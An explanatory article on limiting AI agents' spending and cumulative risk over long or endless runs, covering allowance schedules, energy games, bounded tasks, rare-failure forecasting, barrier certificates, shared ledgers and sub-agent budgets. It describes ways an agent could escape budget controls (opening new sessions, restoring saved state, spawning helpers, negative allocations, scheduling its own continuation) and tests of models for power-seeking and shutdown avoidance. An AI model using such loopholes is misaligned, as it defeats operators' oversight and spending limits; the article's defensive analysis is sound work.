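Mathematically, there is a way round the conflict if the agent can work with less and less. Give it an allowance of B/(t(t + 1)) on day t. Because 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), nearly everything cancels when the allowances are added up, and the total over the first n days is

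B(1 − 1/(n + 1)).

This is below B for every n, so the agent gets something every day for ever and never exceeds the budget. With B at $3,000, the allowances are these:

| Day | Allowance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500.00 | $1,500.00 |
| 2 | $500.00 | $2,000.00 |
| 3 | $250.00 | $2,250.00 |
| 30 | $3.23 | $2,903.23 |
| 365 | $0.02 | $2,991.80 |

From day 548 the allowance is less than a cent. If unused allowance lapses and the cheapest useful purchase costs $2, the agent can't buy anything useful after day 38.

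A different schedule wouldn't help much, because however the owner divides a budget of B, at most B/a days can have an allowance of a or more. For example, a $3,000 budget pays for no more than 300 days at $10, though the owner can choose when those days are.

The method does work for things that have no smallest useful amount. Someone who limits the total chance of an accident can divide that chance into ever smaller pieces, since a probability can be arbitrarily small. The method could also work for a service whose price keeps falling. In Du's figures for economy models, the price per token halved every 1.10 years. If that continued for ever, $3,000 would pay indefinitely for a service that uses the same number of tokens every day and costs about $5.18 a day at the start. But electricity and hardware cost money, so the price must eventually level off, and the conflict then returns.

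In practice, owners avoid the conflict by renewing the budget, so the total is no longer fixed. They can also limit the agent's balance and let it pay for its work from its earnings.

### Whether an agent can stay within bounds for ever

If money can enter the agent's account as well as leave it, the owner needs to know whether the agent has any strategy that keeps the balance from falling below zero. Researchers model this as an energy game, in which the agent and its environment move through a set of situations and each move adds to the account or takes from it. *Fair Quantitative Games* (2025) defines the agent as the winner if some starting sum and some strategy keep the balance at zero or above forever, whatever the environment does.

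Suppose a vending agent can choose between two suppliers each week. With the reliable one, it makes $5 a week. With the cheap one, it makes $40 in an ordinary week and loses $100 in a bad one, and at least two ordinary weeks separate any two bad ones. In the worst case, every third week with the cheap supplier is bad, so the agent loses $100 and makes $80 every three weeks. At a net loss of $20 each time, it would eventually run out of money however much it started with. If it starts with $1,000 and always uses the cheap supplier, its balance could fall below zero in week 139.

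The agent can still win the game. If it always uses the reliable supplier, it never needs any starting money. It can also use the cheap supplier whenever it has at least $100 and the reliable one otherwise, and its balance will never drop below zero.

In a mean-payoff game, the agent tries instead to keep its long-run average gain at zero or above. If the game has a finite number of situations and the agent may choose its starting sum, it can do this exactly when it can keep its account from ever falling below zero, even though the average ignores any finite loss. In either game, if the agent can win at all, it can win with a fixed rule that chooses each move from the current situation alone. Under a rule that wins the mean-payoff game, the environment can't force a loop of situations that loses money overall, because repeating it would bring the average below zero. Any run consists of loops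 that don't lose money overall, plus a remainder that visits no situation twice. With N situations and a loss of at most W per move, the remainder can lose at most (N − 1)W, so a starting sum of that size keeps the account from falling below zero. A designer with a correct model can therefore turn a guarantee about the average into a guarantee about the account at every step.

The question is easier to answer if the account also has a ceiling. With whole dollars and a balance cap of $10,000, each situation has only 10,001 possible balances. A program can first cross out every combination of situation and balance from which the environment can force the balance out of bounds at the next move. It then crosses out every combination from which the environment can force the agent into one already crossed out, and repeats this step until there are no more to cross out. The agent can stay within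 bounds forever from any combination that remains.

The question is harder to answer for more detailed models. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) shows that with several resources, such as money and computing time, the two kinds of game still have the same answer if strategies may use only a fixed amount of memory. But an agent may need unlimited memory to keep several long-run averages up, for example to work on one resource for longer and longer stretches before switching. *Infinite-State Energy Games* (2014) shows that if the agent has a stack of unfinished tasks that can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a winning strategy exists, even with a single resource.

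In an energy game, a strategy must work whatever the environment does, which can be too cautious. If bad weeks are random, with a 10% chance whenever one is possible, always using the cheap supplier earns about $28 a week on average, compared with $5 for the reliable one. A constrained Markov decision process models the environment with probabilities like these. The goal is to find the strategy with the highest expected reward that keeps some expected cost below a limit. A computer can do this efficiently for a small, known model. But the limit applies to an average over all possible runs, so a particular run can exceed it.

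All these methods need a list of what the environment can do. Nobody has one for an agent that trades with real suppliers, and a strategy that wins in the model may lose the first time something happens that isn't on the list. A monitor can block any purchase that would take spending over the budget without such a list, but it can't guarantee that the agent will be able to keep working.

### Tasks with an end

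Some AI safety researchers would rather avoid endless runs. Arbital is an online encyclopedia for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many articles. Its article *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI system can achieve as fully as possible within a limited region, time and amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always brings more paperclips. Later versions of the idea also limit the knowledge the system needs. In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler similarly proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a particular job with limited resources in limited time, without any single agent pursuing open-ended goals.

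A deadline alone doesn't turn a goal into a task. Arbital's example is the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in a Disney film. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, and it tries to maximize its expected score. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom can't be certain, because its cameras might be faulty. If it is 99% sure and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt, the next bucket takes it to 99.5% and the one after to 99.75%. Each bucket raises the expected score slightly, so the broom keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

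Arbital's remedy is to let the broom accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so it has no reason to look for a better one. An external budget of 30 buckets would also limit the flood, even if someone had specified the broom's goal badly. The 95% target, in turn, gives the broom less reason to look for a way round the budget.

Ye and Tan apply a similar idea to today's agents. Their "agent contract" specifies the inputs, the outputs, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a duration, and the conditions for success and for ending early. Every contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. In their experiments, contracts cut token use by 90% in workflows where agents repeatedly revise their work. The definitions conflict when an agent spends exactly $5.00 of a $5.00 budget, because one rule allows use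 up to and including the budget, while another declares the contract violated as soon as use reaches it.

A fixed end removes several of the earlier difficulties. The owner can replace "eventually stops" with a deadline, and the average over the whole task is the total divided by the task's length. A test can also run as long as the task itself.

But the effects of a task can outlast it. Arbital concedes that the broom with the modest goal could still fill the cauldron by flooding the whole workshop, or destroy the world after one o'clock, since neither would lower its score. A purchasing agent could likewise sign a three-year lease in the last minute of a one-day task. The owner can count the lease's full cost against the budget, but effects that nobody has priced are harder to limit.

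Parts of the system may also have open-ended goals. Arbital gives the example of a process inside the AI that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. The system as a whole then isn't limited, even if its overall goal is a task. Advocates of the idea reply that every internal search should have a limit, such as considering ten candidates and choosing one that is good enough. An engineer can write such limits into ordinary software, but nobody knows how to verify them inside a large neural network.

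The objection that matters most to operators is that many useful jobs, such as keeping an office stocked, have no end. An owner can divide such a job into one-day tasks, each with its own $100 budget, but something has to start a new task every morning, and that process has no end either. Over a year, the daily tasks can cost $36,500, the same as under the $100 daily cap.

The division still helps if each task starts from a balance of zero. If the agent that gains $9 a step returns all the money after 1,000 steps, the 1,000-step test covers the full length of each task, and its balance never passes $9,000. If it keeps the money for the next task, however, it exceeds the $10,000 cap at step 112 of that task.

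## Limiting the chance of harm over a long or endless run

Some acts do so much lasting harm that an operator wants to prevent even one. A monitor that counts these acts registers the first only after it has happened, so the operator has to limit the chance that one occurs. That limit can apply to each day (a rate limit) or to the agent's whole life (a cumulative budget).

### A fixed chance every day

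Suppose an agent has access to a company's customer records, and each day there is a chance p of 0.1% that it publishes them by mistake. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one leak in T days is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm each day comes to a 3% chance over a month, 31% over a year and 97% over ten years. To keep the total at 1%, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 36,000 for a one-year run and 1 in 363,000 for a ten-year run. If the run has no end, any fixed daily chance above zero will eventually bring the total above 1%.

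Real days are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the chance of harm over a long run. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden fault that gives it a 1% chance of a leak each day, and the other nine never leak. A randomly chosen agent has a 0.1% chance of a leak on its first day, but its chance over a year is only 9.7%, and it can never exceed 10%. After 100 days without a leak, the owner can lower the estimated chance that the agent is faulty from 10% to 3.9%.

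Dependence can also raise the total chance of a leak. Suppose the leak will happen when a security certificate expires, which is equally likely to be on any of the next 1,000 days. Each day has a 0.1% chance, as before, but a leak within 1,000 days is certain. If the days were independent, the chance would be 63%. In general, if each of T periods has a chance p of a leak, the total chance can be anywhere from p to Tp (or 100%, if that is lower).

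An owner can avoid this uncertainty by defining p as the chance of a leak on a given day if there hasn't been one before. The chance of avoiding a leak for T days is then the product of the daily values of 1 − p, even if the days aren't independent. If p never exceeds 0.1%, the chance of a leak over a year can't exceed 31%.

### A lifetime allowance for risk

To limit the risk over an endless run, the owner can choose a lifetime total d and allow a chance of at most

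d/(t(t + 1))

on day t. These allowances add up to less than d however long the run lasts, as they did when the same schedule divided a sum of money. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. It doesn't require independence, because adding the chances counts any overlap more than once. The lifetime chance of a leak is therefore at most d.

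With d at 1%, the two kinds of limit compare like this:

| Day | Chance of a leak so far at 0.1% a day | Shrinking allowance for that day | Shrinking allowances so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1 in 93,000 | 0.968% |
| 365 | 30.6% | 1 in 13.4 million | 0.997% |
| 3,650 | 97.4% | 1 in 1.3 billion | 0.9997% |

This schedule uses half the lifetime risk on the first day, which few owners would want. They can instead apply the formula to years and divide each year's allowance evenly among its days. The daily allowance is then 1 in 73,000 in the first year and 1 in 4 million in the tenth, and the total still never exceeds 1%.

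A shrinking allowance isn't always enough to prevent an eventual leak. If the allowance on day t is 0.1%/t, the sum grows without limit, and an agent that uses its full allowance every day, with each day's risk independent of the others, will eventually leak the records. But the chance of a leak is still below 1% after ten years and wouldn't reach 50% for more than 10^300 days, so the eventual leak may not matter for any run that an owner cares about.

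### Whether anyone can verify such a small chance

On day 365, the first schedule allows a leak with a chance of about 7.5 in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance is no higher, an owner would need about 40 million independent test days without a leak, which would take one agent about 110,000 years. After one year without a leak, the owner could conclude only that the daily chance is probably below 0.82%. At a daily chance of 0.82%, a leak within a year would be 95% likely.

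An owner might try to reach a low enough daily chance of harm by multiplying probabilities. If the agent attempts something harmful on one day in 1,000, and two monitors each miss one attempt in 100, the chance of an attempt that both miss is 1 in 10 million per day, provided that the monitors fail independently. But if even one harmful attempt in 1,000 falls into a blind spot they share, the daily chance is at least 1 in a million. The owner then has to verify that fewer attempts than that fall into the blind spot, which is a smaller problem than the original but still hard.

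Tests can reveal more if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what they call the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal in one test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. If a model answers n queries once each, with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one bad answer is

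1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes tend to follow a pattern. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and under the pattern it shrinks by another sixth each time the queries become ten times rarer. It would then be about 4.2 for the top query in 10,000 and 3.5 for the top query in 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

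To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer, usually one specific answer, among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of just the extremes, were too low 72% of the time.

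They ran a similar test on misaligned actions. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt it to a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may not match what an agent does in practice.

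Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer, made from 1,000 queries, were typically off by a factor of about 20. With an error that large, a lifetime risk intended to be 1% could actually be 20%. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they relied on later queries resembling the tested ones, which they probably won't over a run of several years. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with recent queries. This would help with gradual change, but not with an attacker who adapts to the model.

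### Barrier certificates

For some systems, a proof can take the place of the 40 million test days. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns every state of the system a number, like a danger score. If the system involves chance, B has to meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average of B over the possible next states is no higher than its present value.

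A quantity that meets the third condition is called a supermartingale. The chance that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. This is because, if we freeze each of a large number of runs at the moment it becomes unsafe, the average of B over all the runs never rises above its starting value. B is at least 1 in every frozen run and at least 0 in the others, so the fraction of frozen runs can't be higher than that starting value. The argument works for any number of steps, so the bound holds for all time.

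Suppose a vending agent's balance rises by $100 in 60% of weeks and falls by $100 in the other 40%, and the owner wants to keep it above zero. Let B be 2/3 raised to the power of the balance in hundreds of dollars. A good week multiplies B by 2/3 and a bad one by 3/2. These average 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1, so the third condition holds. If the agent starts with $1,200, its chance of ever running out of money is at most (2/3)^12, or about 0.77%.

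*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) developed this approach for physical systems that change continuously. The approach doesn't require calculating every state the system might reach, but finding B is hard.

Many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. Suppose the vending agent's price moves up or down by one cent a day with equal chances, and the owner considers it safe while it is within $1 of where it started. The price will eventually wander out, so no function can prove otherwise. But the owner can still get a bound for a limited time by relaxing the third condition, so that the average of B may rise by up to c at each step. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

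B(start) + cT.

Here B can be the square of the price's distance from the start in cents, divided by 10,000. It starts at zero, reaches 1 at the edge of the safe range and rises by an average of 1/10,000 a day. The bound is 3.65% for one year and 36.5% for ten. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, use exponential functions for such finite-time bounds and have a computer search for them. An exponential function rises much more steeply near the edge, which can make the bound far tighter over short periods. For the vending agent's price over one year, it brings the bound down from 3.65% to about two in a million. Over ten years it gives about 51%, which is worse than the simple square. (The true chance over ten years is about 20%.)

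### Why "safe forever" is so hard to guarantee

Nothing pulls the wandering price back, but correcting it at every step doesn't always help. Suppose the agent resets its price to $2 every morning with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cents. A bell curve allows errors of any size, so each morning there is about a 1 in 1.7 million chance that the price is off by more than $1. More generally, if the chance of leaving the safe region at the next step is always at least q > 0, the chance of staying inside for T steps is at most (1 − q)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Noise that never stops and has no maximum size creates such a minimum chance of leaving any bounded safe region, so no certificate can guarantee a nonzero chance of staying safe forever.

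For this agent, though, the chance of leaving the range is 0.2% over ten years and doesn't reach 50% for about 3,300 years. A ten-year guarantee should be enough for an owner.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows when a system can stay safe forever if the noise does have a maximum size. The paper considers a bounded safe region and a system whose next state depends continuously on its present state and a random disturbance. Such a system has some chance of staying safe forever from some starting point if and only if the region contains a refuge, a set of states from which no possible disturbance can push the system out. The method first calculates a refuge, then uses sampled disturbances to estimate the chance of reaching it safely within a fixed time. It requires the range of possible disturbances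 and the exact rule by which the system changes, but not the probability of each disturbance.

The agent that starts with $1,200 has no refuge, since a long enough series of bad weeks could ruin it from any balance. It can still survive forever because its balance has no upper limit and tends to grow away from zero. If the owner caps the balance by removing everything above $3,000, the agent will eventually run out of money, after about 2.9 million weeks on average. With a cap of $1,200, the average is only about 1,900 weeks, or 36 years. An owner who caps an agent's holdings therefore has to leave it enough to survive bad luck.

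Stopping can create a refuge. If the agent stops trading whenever its balance falls to $100, and nothing else costs it money, it never reaches zero. But if it pays $2 a day for the machine's location, as in Vending-Bench 2, it runs out of money 50 days after it stops. Nobody knows the exact rule by which a language-model agent's state changes, so an operator can't calculate a refuge as Wu and colleagues do. The operator can more easily create one, for example by making a halt also cancel all contracts and permissions.

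### Asking for help

An agent could also avoid catastrophe by asking for help when it isn't sure what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often it would have to ask. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs from all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

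The goal is to keep the overall chance of harm close to the mentor's. This requires the total risk added beyond the mentor's own to approach zero, whereas Christiano's low-stakes setting required only that the average shortfall per decision approach zero.

Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with any other.

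Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It then has no advice about at least 9,000 sections, where it guesses between two actions and is wrong about half the time. Because each section is narrow, a wrong action adds an average of only 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 of these mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

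The agent can ask for help less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning can handle. The algorithm usually follows a standard learning method, but before taking an action, it asks for help if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how serious they can be.

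*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to do its job well, in a world that is never reset and where some actions can't be undone. The agent gets nearly as much reward as the mentor would. As before, the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. How fast this fraction falls depends on the number of dimensions n, which is roughly how many independent features the agent needs to describe a situation. The table omits all constants and logarithms from the guaranteed fractions, so only the trend is meaningful.

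| Dimensions | 2024 result, a million rounds | 2025 result, a million rounds | 2025 result, a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 39% |

With ten dimensions, the agent may still have to ask in more than a third of its rounds after a billion rounds, and a purchasing agent's situation surely has more than ten. The 2025 paper says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The number of questions falls slowly, and the algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which remains an open problem. The paper suggests that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

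The guarantee also depends on a planned length. The total extra risk approaches zero as the horizon T grows because the agent chooses a stricter threshold for asking when it plans a longer run. Within a single run, the risk still builds up each round. If the run has no set end, the owner can divide it into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and choose a new threshold for each. The bound on the extra risk eventually shrinks by a nearly constant factor from one stretch to the next, so the bounds add up to a finite total, like the shrinking daily allowances. A longer first stretch lowers that total.

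All this only keeps the agent close to its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each day, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly will probably cause one within two years.

For cases where no mentor is available, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent the option of doing nothing, which is always safe and earns nothing. Acting can earn a limited reward or cause an unlimited loss. The agent acts only in situations close enough to those it already knows, and it permanently stops acting in any group of situations once the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. If situations keep coming from the same fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall approaches zero.

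Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. If an agent always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. But if every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to learn and can't guarantee good results. Their agent still makes bad but not catastrophic mistakes. What counts as catastrophic depends on the horizon, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. Their guarantee sets no lifetime limit on harms that later rewards can't offset, such as the leaked customer records.

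## Keeping one count across sessions, copies and sub-agents

A cumulative budget limits the total only if its count never goes back to zero. If a budget of B resets every period P, the agent has had at most t/P + 1 allowances by time t, so

U(t) ≤ B + (B/P)t.

A budget of B that resets every period P is a rate limit with a burst allowance of B and a steady rate of B/P. If the office purchasing agent's $3,000 budget resets on the first of every month, the agent can spend $36,000 in a year.

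Some budgets reset when a new session starts, not on a fixed date. Docker's *Budget*, a page in the manual for the company's agent software, describes limits on money, tokens and working time that cover one session. Spending adds up across all the messages in the session, because a limit that renewed with every message "would not be a ceiling at all". But each new session starts with a fresh budget, and Docker says this is not a lifetime quota. If a scheduler opens a session every hour with a budget of $0.50, the agent can spend $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. If the agent can open sessions itself, P has no fixed length and the budget doesn't even limit the rate of spending.

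### A privacy allowance that renewed every day

In 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some data from users, such as the emoji and new words they typed, under differential privacy. This method adds random noise to each item before it leaves the user's device. A number called ε measures how much a report can still reveal. Changing what the user typed changes the probability of any particular noisy report by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. If a device sends two reports with separate noise, their probabilities multiply, so the combined factor is at most e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Privacy losses therefore add up, which is known as composition, and a privacy budget is a limit on their sum.

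Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered Apple's software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* to find out how much privacy loss it allowed. Each item added 1 or 2 to the loss. The system permitted a loss of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data and renewed the allowance daily, so the permitted loss after a year was 5,840. Even a loss of 16 means that the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of almost nine million depending on the user's data. The software kept the balances of unused allowance in a database on the user's computer. In one example the emoji balance was 36, although the system added only 1 a day, so unused allowance seems to have rolled over.

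The sum is an upper bound, and it assumes that someone can tell which reports came from the same person. Apple said it attached no identifiers and periodically deleted the reports from its servers, which makes it harder to link them to one person. But users then have to trust Apple's handling of the data, even though Apple had promised privacy even from itself. Tang and colleagues called for sensible defaults on privacy loss, both per day and over a device's lifetime.

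Apple later published its settings, which are still rate limits. For emoji it gave an ε of 4 and one report a day, and for new words an ε of 8 and two reports a day.

### What the ledger belongs to

To keep one lasting count, an operator first has to decide what to attach it to. The narrower the choice, the more easily the agent can get a fresh budget.

| The ledger belongs to | The agent gets a fresh allowance when |
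|---|---|
| A process | The program restarts |
| A session | Someone, or a scheduler, opens a new session |
| An account or access key | The agent gets another account or key |
| An approved task | Someone approves another task |
| An owner | The work passes to another owner |

A single ledger for all of an owner's agents is the hardest to get around, but one busy agent can use up the allowance for the others. An operator can combine levels, for example by setting a budget for each task and a larger one for the owner.

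For some harms, the system should keep one count for each person who could be harmed. If ten agents may each disclose five facts about a customer, together they can disclose 50 while each stays within its budget. NASA avoids a similar problem with radiation exposure by keeping one record for each astronaut across all missions.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that gives agents data from a company's reports and keeps one ledger for each approved task. All the agents working on the task share the ledger, so the first agent can't get more data by creating helpers. The ledger records which facts the gateway has released, so repeating a query adds nothing to the count, but copying a table page by page adds every new fact. Tracking individual facts makes queries use 22 to 144 times the resources of direct ones, and the gateway could handle only 55% of 40 test queries written by language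 models.

The count covers released facts, not everything the agent knows. An agent can work out any 64-bit value in 64 queries by asking whether it is above a threshold and halving the remaining range with each question. That is within the default limit of 128 query outcomes. A second approved task also gets a new ledger, even if it concerns the same customers. Wu acknowledges that the total across tasks therefore depends on whoever approves them.

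### Where to keep the ledger

The agent shouldn't hold the only record of its own usage. If it keeps the count in its notes, it can lose the count when it summarises them, or change it by mistake or on purpose. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the surrounding infrastructure keep the record, sign it and check it before every action. The infrastructure also sets limits at the start of each session, including limits on compute cost, irreversible effects and depth of delegation, and the agent can't negotiate them. Because these limits are set separately for each session, they don't cap the total across sessions.

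An agent can overspend if its ledger is saved with the rest of its state. Suppose an operator saves the purchasing agent's entire state, ledger included, when it has spent $500 of its $3,000 budget. The agent spends another $2,000 and crashes. When the operator restores the saved state, the ledger again shows $500, so the agent can spend another $2,500, for a total of $5,000. Two copies started from the same saved state could spend $2,500 each. The ledger therefore has to stay outside anything that someone can restore or copy.

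*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this principle to permissions in a system for agents that keep memories, start child processes and save themselves as reusable images. When an operator starts a copy from a saved state, the copy gets only the permissions in that state that the source still has, so an old state can't restore a permission that someone has since withdrawn. An administrator with direct access to the database can still alter the records, so the operator has to trust that person.

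A protected ledger can still contain wrong numbers. If Docker's software has no price for a model, such as one a company runs on its own servers, it counts nothing toward the dollar limit. The software warns the user, but an agent that uses only such models never reaches the limit.

### Reserving the cost or recording it afterwards

Docker's software checks the limits between turns, so an agent can exceed them by the cost of the turn in progress. The monitor that Ye and Tan built for their agent contracts also checks between actions, because the full token count of a model call is known only when the call ends. In one of their trials, a runaway agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A single overrun matters little on a long run, but if the budget resets every session, the agent can exceed it in every session.

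The alternative is to reserve the most an action could cost, refuse the action if the reservation doesn't fit the budget, and refund whatever was not spent. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a small library that does this for language model calls. On a task with a two-cent limit, five other setups each overspent in all 30 trials, while the library never did. Three of the five counted steps instead of money, and the other two checked the cost only after each call.

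Reservation works only if the estimate is high enough, and a high estimate ties up money. The library's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. If a call costs $1 and the library reserves $5, an agent with $4 left has to stop, although it could afford four more calls. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds about one to two seconds to each call. Reserving enough is harder for models that reason before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length doesn't include.

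*Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring agents' sessions, limits the length of the model's next response to the tokens left in the budget. FactGate runs the query first, so it can calculate exactly how much of the budget the result would use instead of estimating it, and releases the result only if it fits. This works because the harm comes from releasing the data. It wouldn't work for a payment, which does its harm as soon as the agent makes it.

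### What outlives a session

Closing a session doesn't undo what the agent set up during it. If an agent runs out of money, it can save its progress to a memory file and continue in the next session with a fresh allowance. If it has also scheduled that session, nobody else has to start it.

Accounts left open, such as one for a rented server, keep costing money after the session ends. The infrastructure should list everything the session created, so the operator can cancel each item or charge its full cost to the ledger that carries over between sessions. The list has to include access keys and child agents, since either could let the work continue under another name.

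### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that delegates work can also delegate part of its budget. Let B be the agent's budget, c the amount it uses itself, and B₁ to B_k the budgets of all the children it ever creates. The conservation rule is

c + B₁ + … + B_k ≤ B.

If every agent obeys this rule, the first agent and all its descendants together can't use more than the first agent's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no children, each of which stays within its own budget. If an agent's children each stay within their budgets, counting everything their own descendants use, then together they use at most B₁ + … + B_k. Adding the agent's own use c gives at most B, so the agent and its descendants also stay within its budget. Repeating this step for each parent in turn extends the result to the first agent.

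Suppose the purchasing agent has $3,000 and five sub-agents. It gives $700 to the sub-agent for paper, $600 to the one for furniture, $500 to the one for drinks, $400 to the one for cleaning and $200 to the one for repairs, a total of $2,400. It can spend $200 itself and hold back $400. If the furniture agent starts two helpers and gives each $250 of its $600, it keeps $100. As long as all eight agents stay within their limits, their total spending can't exceed $3,000.

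If each of the five sub-agents instead got its own copy of the $3,000 budget, the group could spend $18,000. If each sub-agent also had five helpers with $3,000 each, the group could spend $93,000. A rule that no agent's limit can exceed its parent's wouldn't prevent this, because all the limits would be equal.

The rule has to cover children that have finished as well as those still working. If the parent counted only current children, it could start five new ones every morning and spend $2,400 a day. When a child finishes, the parent should get back only what the child didn't spend. Ye and Tan, whose agent contracts work this way, suggest keeping 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve and returning unspent money to a common pool that other agents can draw on.

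The amounts also have to be zero or more. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a child a negative one. A parent with $3,000 could give a child −$1,000 and keep $4,000. The sum would still be $3,000, so the rule above would hold. The next version rejected negative amounts.

Fixed shares can leave one sub-agent without money while another has plenty. Docker's software lets agents draw on one shared budget instead, which wastes less. But one agent can then spend it all before the others begin, and the software needs to handle agents that spend at the same time.

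### Three ways to enforce the division

Ye and Tan enforce the rule while the agents run. They tested it with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, and found no case in which the shares added up to more than the parent's budget. This result doesn't cover what the agents actually used, and the runaway agent that used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 came from the same experiment.

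*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the rule before the first model call. The program goes through the planned agents once and rejects any plan in which the shares are too large, before that plan wastes any money. The check takes almost no computation and covers six quantities, including tokens, tool calls and retries.

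In the paper's example, a coordinator may make 100 tool calls, and its three sub-agents get 50, 15 and 35. This leaves no calls for the coordinator itself, which shows how easily a planner can forget the c in the rule. The proof also assumes that each tool uses a known, fixed amount of the budget. If that amount varies at random, the guarantee applies only to the average, unless the planner adds a margin. The proof holds only if each agent stays within its share, so someone still has to monitor usage during the run.

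Khan's library prevents a different error, in which a programmer accidentally lets two agents use the same money. It relies on affine types, a feature of the programming language Rust that lets a program use a value at most once. Splitting a budget uses up the original and leaves only the parts. A program that copies a budget, or uses it again after splitting it, won't compile. The library still enforces the limit with ordinary arithmetic while the program runs.

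The compiler enforces this only within a single process, so it can't stop an operator from starting the same program twice, each time with $3,000. The protection also requires Rust, and none of the 21 agent projects in Khan's survey is written in it.

| Method | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor (Ye and Tan) | Between actions | One action can exceed the limit |
| Check of the plan (Talluri and colleagues) | Before the run | Needs costs that are known in advance |
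| Affine types (Khan) | When the programmer compiles the code | Protects only within one process |

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan also collected reports of agents that spent more than their users intended. The catalogue contains 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 and 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days because of a fault in Anthropic's coding agent. The most common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Delegation to several agents was involved in 11 of the 110 entries.

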